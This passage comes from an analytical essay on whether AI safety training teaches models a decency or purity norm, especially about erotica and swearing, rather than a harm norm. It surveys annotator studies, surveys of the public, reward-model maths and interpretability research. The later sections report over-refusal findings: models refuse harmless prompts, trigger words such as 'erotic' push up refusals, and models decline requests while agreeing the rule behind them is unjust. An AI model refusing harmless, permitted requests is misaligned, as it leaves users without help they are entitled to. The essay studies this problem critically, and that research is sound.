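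People with traditional values were more offended by swearing and less offended by racism. Those who believed that hate speech does harm were much more offended by the racist posts, but this belief did not predict their reaction to the swearing.

A defender of dyadic morality could fairly object that the questions about harm concerned minorities, so they wouldn't be expected to predict reactions to swearing about mosquitoes. A question about whether bad language harms children might have predicted them. But empathy is a more general trait, and it didn't predict offence at swearing either.

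The result fits a decency norm better than a purity norm. Sap and colleagues measured traditionalism by asking how much people value obedience, self-restraint, respect for elders, and customs. Only the item on self-restraint, which mentions "resistance to temptations", comes close to purity. People who endorse the other items seem to think there is a proper way to behave and that swearing departs from it.

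A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the differences between people, and this one is based on five posts. In a follow-up, 173 annotators rated 571 posts and answered one question about each attitude. Traditionalism no longer significantly predicted offence at ordinary swear words, and conservative politics was only a marginally significant predictor. These posts could also be racist or written in African American English, which makes the results harder to compare. Traditionalism did predict offence at posts with slurs and other vulgar words for groups of people.

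The study still shows a danger of combining swearing and racism under one label such as "toxic". If the first result is typical, a company that hired mainly traditional annotators would get data somewhat stricter on swearing and more lenient on racism. Sap and colleagues also asked how offensive each post would seem "to anyone", but they averaged the answers with people's own reactions, so their main results don't separate personal reactions from judgments about how others would react.

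### Offensive language in 21 countries

Purity seems to matter only a little when people around the world rate offensive language. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate English social media comments on a five-point scale, then complete the revised moral foundations questionnaire. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group of countries that included China (both 0.80).

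Differences in care and purity statistically explained part of the gap between regions, but the effect for care was about five times as large as the effect for purity. Within a country, people who scored one point above their compatriots on care rated the comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity. Two people at opposite ends of the purity scale, which runs from 1 to 5, would therefore differ by only about 0.2 points in their ratings.

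Even that small link is partly circular. The questionnaire's purity items include the one about being upset by foul language, so people who dislike swearing score higher on purity by definition. Half the participants also received a definition of extremely offensive language that began with "profanity". The study covered insults and other online comments, so its results may not hold for erotica, where purity probably matters more.

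Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, whereas countries accounted for 2.9 per cent and regions for 0.7 per cent. Replacing annotators with others from the same city could therefore change a company's labels a good deal. Hiring from more countries won't by itself produce a neutral standard, though it is worthwhile for other reasons.

Davani and colleagues also checked whose ratings matched the scores from Perspective, Google's tool for online comments. The match was slightly closer for people who scored high on care, and the paper reports no similar result for purity. If purity has influenced how Perspective scores toxicity, this comparison didn't detect it.

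### Whether clearer instructions help

Companies can reduce the influence of annotators' values by telling them what to look for. When Davani and colleagues gave participants a definition, regional differences shrank but remained significant. MLCommons's instruction to judge strictly by the policy should also limit the effect of any one annotator's distaste for erotica, but the policy may already contain a norm against erotica.

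Another option is to ask annotators about the content without mentioning harm. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) tests a method for suppressing risky content in image generators. Three annotators rated each picture's "perceived sexual explicitness" from 1, for no sexual content, to 5, for explicit sexual content. Someone who enjoys erotic art and someone who finds it degrading could both give the same picture a 5, even if they disagree about whether it does harm.

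The researchers still treated a lower score as a success for safety, so they were the ones who judged sexual content to be a risk. The annotators only measured how much of it remained. This at least makes clear who decided that the content was unsafe, whereas a rating for "harmful or offensive" obscures that decision because it averages about 30 opinions per image.

### What the public wants models to refuse

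Annotators work for whoever designs the task, but companies can also ask the public what the rules should be. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80 per cent of the time.

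Disagreement was concentrated in a few areas, including political content and "sexual or graphic content". Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* includes one of the prompts, a request for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed.

Many participants were more permissive about erotica than the rule. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that a large share supported allowing it for consenting adults. The summary gives no percentage, so "a large share" could mean a majority or much less. OpenAI said that this matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work, and postponed the change.

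The participants' support is limited evidence because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These are the best harm-based reasons for a restriction, and some participants might have changed their minds if the survey had raised them. But without those reasons, the main grounds left for refusing a love story are decency and purity, which many participants evidently didn't find sufficient.

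This is weak evidence about the general public. Participants had to read English and chose to take part in a study of AI, so they may resemble the permissive Philadelphia students more than the poorer adults Haidt interviewed. OpenAI also selected the prompts.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether those who wanted a refusal gave harm or decency as their reason. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release from the same project, comes closer to showing people's reasons. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria themselves and rated them from −10, for something a model should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. "Don't respond with erotica or gore" was one of the rules used to generate the prompts, but none of the examples Hitzig and colleagues discuss is about erotica.

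Their examples also suggest that participants' reasons may be hard to recover, because the criteria they give describe a good answer without always explaining why it is good. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the model to avoid moral or religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. Similarly, a request that the model "keep it tasteful" could come from a worried parent or from someone who finds explicit writing vulgar.

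Hitzig and colleagues also made a condensed version that keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. It would probably drop a minority's objection to erotica on grounds of decency. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, so a researcher could sort the criteria for sexual prompts by whether they mention someone who might be hurt.

Future surveys could ask more directly. Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the law should forbid distributing pornography to everyone, only to people under 18, or to nobody. Surveys could offer the same options for erotic writing by chatbots. People who wanted a ban only for minors would mostly be worried about children. People who wanted a ban for everyone could then say who would be hurt if a verified adult read an erotic story alone, and whether they would still want the ban if they learned that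 nobody would be hurt.

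## What training passes on to the model, and tests that show it

An annotator's opinion affects users only if training turns it into model behaviour. A decency norm can enter at any of the several stages of training, whatever the engineers call the data.

### From a label to a disposition

Training starts with the choice of text. In 2019 Google built C4, a collection of web pages used to train many early language models, and deleted every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms, whether the page was pornography or sex education. Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied the deleted pages in 2021 and found that only about a third were mainly sexual. The filter also removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in White-aligned English. This kind of filtering mostly leaves a model with little information about a subject,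 while a tendency to refuse comes mainly from later stages of training.

In the classic later stage of training, people compare the model's replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for an early assistant. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define harm and mostly let the workers interpret it "as they see fit". The researchers' own examples of a harmful reply were help with a bank robbery and toxic language, so the task covered rudeness as well as crime. Engineers then trained a separate reward model to predict the workers' choices, and used its scores as rewards when training the assistant.

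In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the published data, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. They sorted the workers' provocations into ten groups, including sexual content, offensive language, theft, violence and drugs. Some workers asked about bestiality or violent crime, while others apparently thought talking about farts was harmful. The data don't record severity, so every comparison counts equally.

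Chehbouni and colleagues also labelled about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. The model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem in only 11.8 per cent of them. It failed to answer properly in 44.5 per cent, and the remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful but less so than the alternative. Training on such comparisons gives a model few explanations of why a request is wrong, and many examples in which workers preferred a useless reply to a rude one.

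The results also depend on which annotators' answers the engineers keep. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the workers' harm labels with about ten written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer under one of the principles, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers under a principle, and its choices replace human ones in training the reward model, though people still judge helpfulness.

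One instruction has the model look for ways in which its reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Some readers could consider an explicit love scene "unethical" or "toxic" even if it injures no one. The researchers also wanted the assistant to avoid "offensive language and sentiment", so they deliberately made decency part of harmlessness. Because the principles are written down, outsiders can at least see that they mix decency with harm. LangChain, a library for building AI applications, lists similar principles for developers to use, including one about whether the assistant said anything "offensive or harmful".

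More recent methods use longer texts. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which trains a model on its safety policies so that it can recall and reason about the relevant rule before answering. With GPT-5 in August 2025, the company introduced "safe completions", a training method that penalizes outputs that break the policy, more heavily for serious violations, and rewards helpfulness within those limits. Claude's constitution gives the model reasons as well as rules. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents a method that starts alignment during pretraining.

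A model trained on policy text can in principle learn a decency rule with its conditions, such as "no explicit scenes unless the operator allows them". But if a grader deducts points for erotica as a safety violation, the score doesn't show whether the deduction was for harm or indecency.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model gives each reply a score, r. Engineers usually fit the scores so that, for two replies A and B,

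P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, so that the predicted probabilities match how often people prefer one kind of reply to another.

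Suppose that raters object to two things, injury (h) and indecency (d), and that each is either absent (0) or present (1). Their objections have weights w_h and w_d, so the score that describes their choices is

r = −(w_h × h) − (w_d × d).

Let w_h be 2 and w_d be 1. Raters who compare various replies with one that is both harmless and decent will then choose as follows:

| The other reply | How often raters prefer the harmless, decent reply | Gap in scores the model learns |
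|---|---|---|
| Harmful but decent | 88% | 2 |
| Harmless but indecent | 73% | 1 |
| Harmful and indecent | 95% | 3 |

With enough comparisons of each kind, the reward model recovers both weights. The formula doesn't include the question the raters answered, so if they would make the same choices when asked which reply was "more harmful", "worse" or "ruder", the model learns the same scores.

Forcing raters to choose makes this more likely. When both replies are harmless and one contains a swear word, raters can't use injury to choose between them. Even raters who give indecency a weight of only 0.2 will pick the clean reply 55 per cent of the time, and that small preference will be detectable in a large dataset.

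The weights for injury (w_h) and indecency (w_d) can't be separated if the two always occur together. The raters then compare only replies with neither problem and replies with both, so the model can learn only that w_h + w_d = 3. Weights of 3 and 0 fit the data perfectly, and so do 2 and 1, or 0 and 3. A harmless love scene would lose 0, 1 or 3 points, respectively.

The training method determines which of the possible weights the model learns. Many methods favour small weights, for instance through a penalty proportional to w_h² + w_d². If the weights must sum to 3, that penalty is smallest when each is 1.5. The model would then mark indecency down by 1.5 points, even if its raters cared only about injury. A real reward model is a large neural network with far more than two weights, but its training data can contain the same ambiguity. It may learn to rely on whichever feature is easier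 to detect, and explicit words are usually easier to detect than injury.

In practice the two will be correlated, but not perfectly. If the correlation is 0.95, engineers need about ten times as many comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated.

The next step can turn a mild preference into something close to a ban. Engineers often train the assistant to earn a high reward while staying near its original behaviour, and a number β sets how strongly they hold it back. Ideally, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model originally wrote an explicit version of a scene half the time and a tame version the other half. More than a quarter of the raters' choices favoured the explicit version, and its reward is 1 point lower. If β is 0.2, the odds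 of the explicit version fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and it appears less than 1 per cent of the time.

### A test with four cells

The remedy for two features that occur together is to write requests in which they don't. A two-by-two design crosses harmful or harmless with decent or indecent and keeps the subject constant. The percentages below are what two imaginary models would do:

| Request | Refusals if only injury matters | Refusals if indecency matters too |
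|---|---|---|
| Harmless, decent: a story about two invented adults having an affair, without explicit detail | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, indecent: the same story with explicit detail | 2% | 27% |
| Harmful, decent: a false account of a named colleague's affair, without explicit detail, to send round the office | 88% | 88% |
| Harmful, indecent: the same false account with explicit detail | 88% | 99% |

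These figures come from simple formulas for the log-odds of refusing: −4 + 6h for the first model and −4 + 6h + 3d for the second. A researcher would work backwards from the observed refusals, comparing the two harmless requests to estimate the effect of indecency and the two decent ones to estimate the effect of injury. If explicit detail raises refusals only when the request is also harmful, the model may be treating it as something that makes an injury worse.

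Two hundred prompts per cell would usually be enough to distinguish a 10 per cent refusal rate from a 20 per cent one. The same design works for swearing, with a birthday card full of swear words and a politely worded bullying message. For gore, researchers could compare a gruesome battle scene in a novel with a message that taunts a murder victim's family but contains no gore.

A difference between the two harmless cells wouldn't show that the model has a norm, because the model might be reacting to particular words. To check, researchers would need a sexual-health leaflet full of explicit terms and an equally explicit love scene without them. The model should refuse the leaflet if it reacts to words and the scene if it applies a decency norm. Researchers should also repeat the test with an instruction saying that the user is a verified adult and the service allows explicit fiction. If the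 model still refuses, a purity norm is more plausible, although poor instruction-following would produce the same result.

None of the model studies discussed below runs this full design, for sexual content, profanity or gore.

### Refusals by category

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is still a problem in leading models, though many older examples of it are out of date. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports that the models it tested refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words. They refused 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

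Some of these refusals come from a separate filter run by the provider, not from the chatbot. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2 per cent. The user's request goes unanswered either way, but only the model's own refusals can show what it learned in training, because the filter's refusals are evidence about the filter's taxonomy.

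Most published figures on sexual content don't measure whether models learn purity norms from training. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark from September, reports how many of the replies that its reference labels counted as safe were refusals. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, refusals made up 77.7 per cent of the safe replies to prompts about sexual and vulgar content, 70.7 per cent for violence and terrorism, and 70.2 per cent for illegal activities. The share was highest for sexual and vulgar content, but by only seven points, and the prompts were risky or adversarial. The benchmark also puts sexual and vulgar content in one category, so it can't show which of them the model avoids.

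*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read both images and text for over-refusal across 12 categories of hazard. The models were especially cautious about suicide and self-harm and about child sexual exploitation, and GPT-5 was oversensitive on both. This pattern fits a concern about harm applied too broadly, since both subjects involve very serious injuries to vulnerable people. If decency were the main cause of over-refusal, one would expect the models to be especially cautious about adult sexual content instead.

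The way researchers select prompts can hide the most informative cases, which are sexual requests that harm no one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, assembled 200 "harmful prompts" and kept only those that Llama Guard 3 had classed as unsafe. Since Llama Guard 3 counts erotica as unsafe, a request for a love scene can enter the set as a harmful prompt without anyone identifying an injury. Averaging can also hide these cases. The over-refusal test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* includes 962 prompts from ten sensitive categories and 214 from XSTest, but reports the average of the two sets, so a model could refuse every harmless sexual request and still get a respectable score.

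### The words that most provoke refusal

The strongest evidence that indecency itself affects refusals comes from a study of single words, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026). Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested eight open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They first found the direction in which harmful words tend to shift each model's internal activity just before it starts to answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, they then added each of 71,583 words to the end of 48 harmless prompts and measured how far the word pushed the model in that direction.

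Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent sexual crimes ranked highest. The top ten included words for terrible injuries, such as "rapist" and "infanticide", but also "smut" and "erotic", which name no injury. "Bomb" ranked lower, at the 97th percentile, and fell to the 70th in a second ranking based on ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses.

The researchers added the ten highest words from that second ranking to 20 new harmless prompts. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. The list again combined paedophilia and a racial slur with words like "masturbate" and "pornographic". In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. This makes the refusals more understandable, because a request for a short story that ends with the word "pornographic" could easily be a clumsy request for pornography.

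This is what one would expect from a reward model that had learned to penalize indecency, but the rival explanation also predicts it. On that view, the models react to words that often accompanied harmful requests in training, and have no norm about sex. Sexual words appear in requests for abuse material, harassment and fake nudes, and training data may contain far fewer examples of those words in requests the model should answer.

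*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) supports part of this explanation with an experiment. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 about safety, and varied only how the safety answers were written. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest when the safety answers began with a stock apology and refusal, 71 per cent when they gave only a reason, and 80 per cent when the reason named the particular act that was wrong. In the last case, it still declined nearly all the harmful requests in the paper's standard tests. A stock refusal gives the model little to learn from except the words in the request, while a specific reason identifies which feature of the request matters, much as the two-by-two design does for researchers.

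The models take some account of context as well as individual words. Zhang and colleagues found that their direction clearly separated safe prompts containing the word "kill" from unsafe ones containing it. The researchers didn't compare models before and after safety training, so they can't establish where the sensitivity comes from. The rankings differed a good deal between models, although 60 words were in the top 1 per cent for all eight.

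A reaction to words explains this result better than a decency norm does, since a stray word at the end of a prompt is hardly an act that anyone could condemn. The models may still have a decency norm, and the two explanations overlap, because raters who disliked vulgar words would train a model to avoid them. In terms of the earlier formula, the experiment suggests that something like w_d is above zero in these models, but it doesn't show whether raters disliked indecency or whether indecency was simply a sign of injury.

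### Whether models find a victim in harmless taboo acts

A model that has learned a purity norm should condemn acts that are disgusting but harmless. If it has also learned to describe impurity as harm, it should name a victim even when the story has none.

*MM-MoralBench* (2024) comes closest to testing this. It showed vision-language models scenes of wrongdoing based on moral foundations theory and asked the models to judge and classify them. Most did worst on sanctity, the theory's other name for purity. People rated the sanctity violations as the most wrong, but the models often labeled them acceptable or unrelated to morality. When the models did label one a violation, they often classified it under care or fairness instead.

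That second mistake looks like dyadic completion, since the model labels an impure act as one that hurts or cheats somebody. But choosing "care" from a list isn't the same as naming a victim, and the model may choose the moral category that appears most often in its training text. The first result, that the models were more lenient about impurity than people were, counts against the idea that training instils a strong purity norm, at least in models from 2024.

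*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on stories about harm, fairness and purity while shifting their internal activity towards disgust. The models then condemned the acts more strongly, but their condemnation still largely followed how harmful they judged each act to be. This is roughly the compromise that research on people suggests. The analysis combined all three kinds of story, so the link with harm may be weaker for the purity stories alone.

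Researchers could test this more directly by giving models new stories like Haidt's tale of the man and the chicken and asking who, if anyone, was worse off. The stories would have to be new because the originals and decades of commentary on them are in the models' training data. Researchers could run the test on a base model and on the same model after harmlessness training. If only the second version invented victims, harmlessness training would be the likely cause.

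### Harm, purity and refusal inside the model

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside seven open base models and their seven further-trained counterparts, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, they searched for a direction in the model's internal representations that distinguished that foundation from breaches of ordinary social norms. They found one for every foundation in all seven base models. The clearest was for sanctity, in Qwen2.5-7B.

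The models had therefore learned to distinguish purity from convention before any harmlessness training, presumably from text written by people. Later training sharpened the direction for sanctity in Mistral-7B but blurred all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. If harmlessness training routinely added a purity norm, the changes would probably be more consistent.

The separate directions are weaker evidence for moral foundations theory over harm-based accounts than Yu and colleagues think. Stories about purity tend to mention bodies, food and sex, while stories about care mention injuries and cruelty, so a model could distinguish them by subject alone. Defenders of dyadic morality also don't deny that incest differs from assault. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing one foundation's direction damages a model's text about that foundation more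 than its text about the others. This is better evidence that the model uses the distinction, but the experiment was preliminary and did not compare these results with the effect of removing random directions.

Identifying which kind of norm applies is also different from judging by it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 227 pairs of phrases, in which one phrase described something better than the other. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, while others differed in manners, prudence, taste or evidence. The same internal components produced the verdict for each kind of pair. When the prompt included the word "morally", those components accounted for the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the others. Yet when asked which standard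 a pair involved, the models favoured the right one between 81 and 92 per cent of the time.

The models thus use shared components to judge a theft and a rude remark, but can still tell the two apart. If erotica and fraud activated the same components, that wouldn't show that the model represents erotica as harmful, because the components might register only that something is bad by some standard. The study didn't include purity, and only 22 of the pairs concerned manners.

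Refusal also has its own representation. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, compared a model's internal state at the end of the user's request with its state just before answering. The states clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its state was closer to the harmless group at the first point and closer to the refused group at the second.

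To test whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, and altered their internal activity before they replied. Pushing a model in the harmfulness direction changed its answer about a harmless request from "no" to "certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "no". In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical. *HARC* (2026) also treats them as separable, and proposes training that ties them together.

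This suggests how a company could train a model to refuse erotica without teaching it that erotica is harmful. The model would represent a love scene as harmless and still refuse to write it. These results don't show whether models do this for sexual content, because they don't separate it from other subjects. Researchers could easily test this on an open model by measuring where explicit love scenes fall along the harmfulness direction, with fraud at one end and soup recipes at the other. If the scenes fell near fraud, training would have taught the model to represent them as harmful as well as to refuse them.

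There is weaker evidence that models use the same refusal mechanism for sex and crime. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edited small models to refuse more requests in one category and measured the effect on others. Editing Gemma-3-4B to refuse sexual requests raised its refusal rate for them from 55 to 95 per cent, and for requests about crime from 64 to 92 per cent. Editing it to refuse requests about crime raised sexual refusals to 85 per cent. But the sexual edit also raised refusals in the health category from 10 to 70 per cent, so it probably made the model more reluctant in general. The sets of health and sexual requests also appear to be very small.

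Models can also separate refusal from judgment in what they write. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations with requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 such requests, although in most cases they discussed why the rule didn't deserve obedience. The requests weren't about decency, but the results show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model endorses the rule behind it.

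### Guard models that read the deployer's rules

A company that wants a decency rule doesn't have to train a chatbot to treat indecency as a harm. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open guard models that apply the deployer's policy to text. The filters tested by Piao and colleagues do the same for images. A public library could write, "Do not allow explicit sex or swearing. These rules concern what suits a library and do not imply that the material is dangerous." A publisher of romance novels could use the same guard model with a policy that permits both.

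In the earlier notation, the deployer now chooses w_d openly instead of inheriting it from anonymous raters, and can change it without retraining. Researchers could also use this arrangement to test the guard model, by giving it a policy that expressly permits erotica and counting how often it still flags harmless love scenes. If it flagged them more often than equally permitted violence, it would be applying a norm from its training that the deployer had not asked for.

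In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, IBM researchers Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) trained six small add-ons to a language model, each of which rewrites one kind of unwanted reply. The add-ons are named harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and violence. A deployer can remove the profanity add-on and keep the violence one after a little retraining of the component that chooses between them. The paper calls all six "harm types", including profanity, even though one of them is itself named "harm".

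Separate add-ons can still share norms. Granite Guardian, another IBM guard model, supplied the labels that distinguish the six categories, so the add-ons inherit its threshold for what counts as sexual content. A permissive guard also can only let replies through, so the romance publisher still won't get an explicit scene if the chatbot learned in training to refuse to write one.
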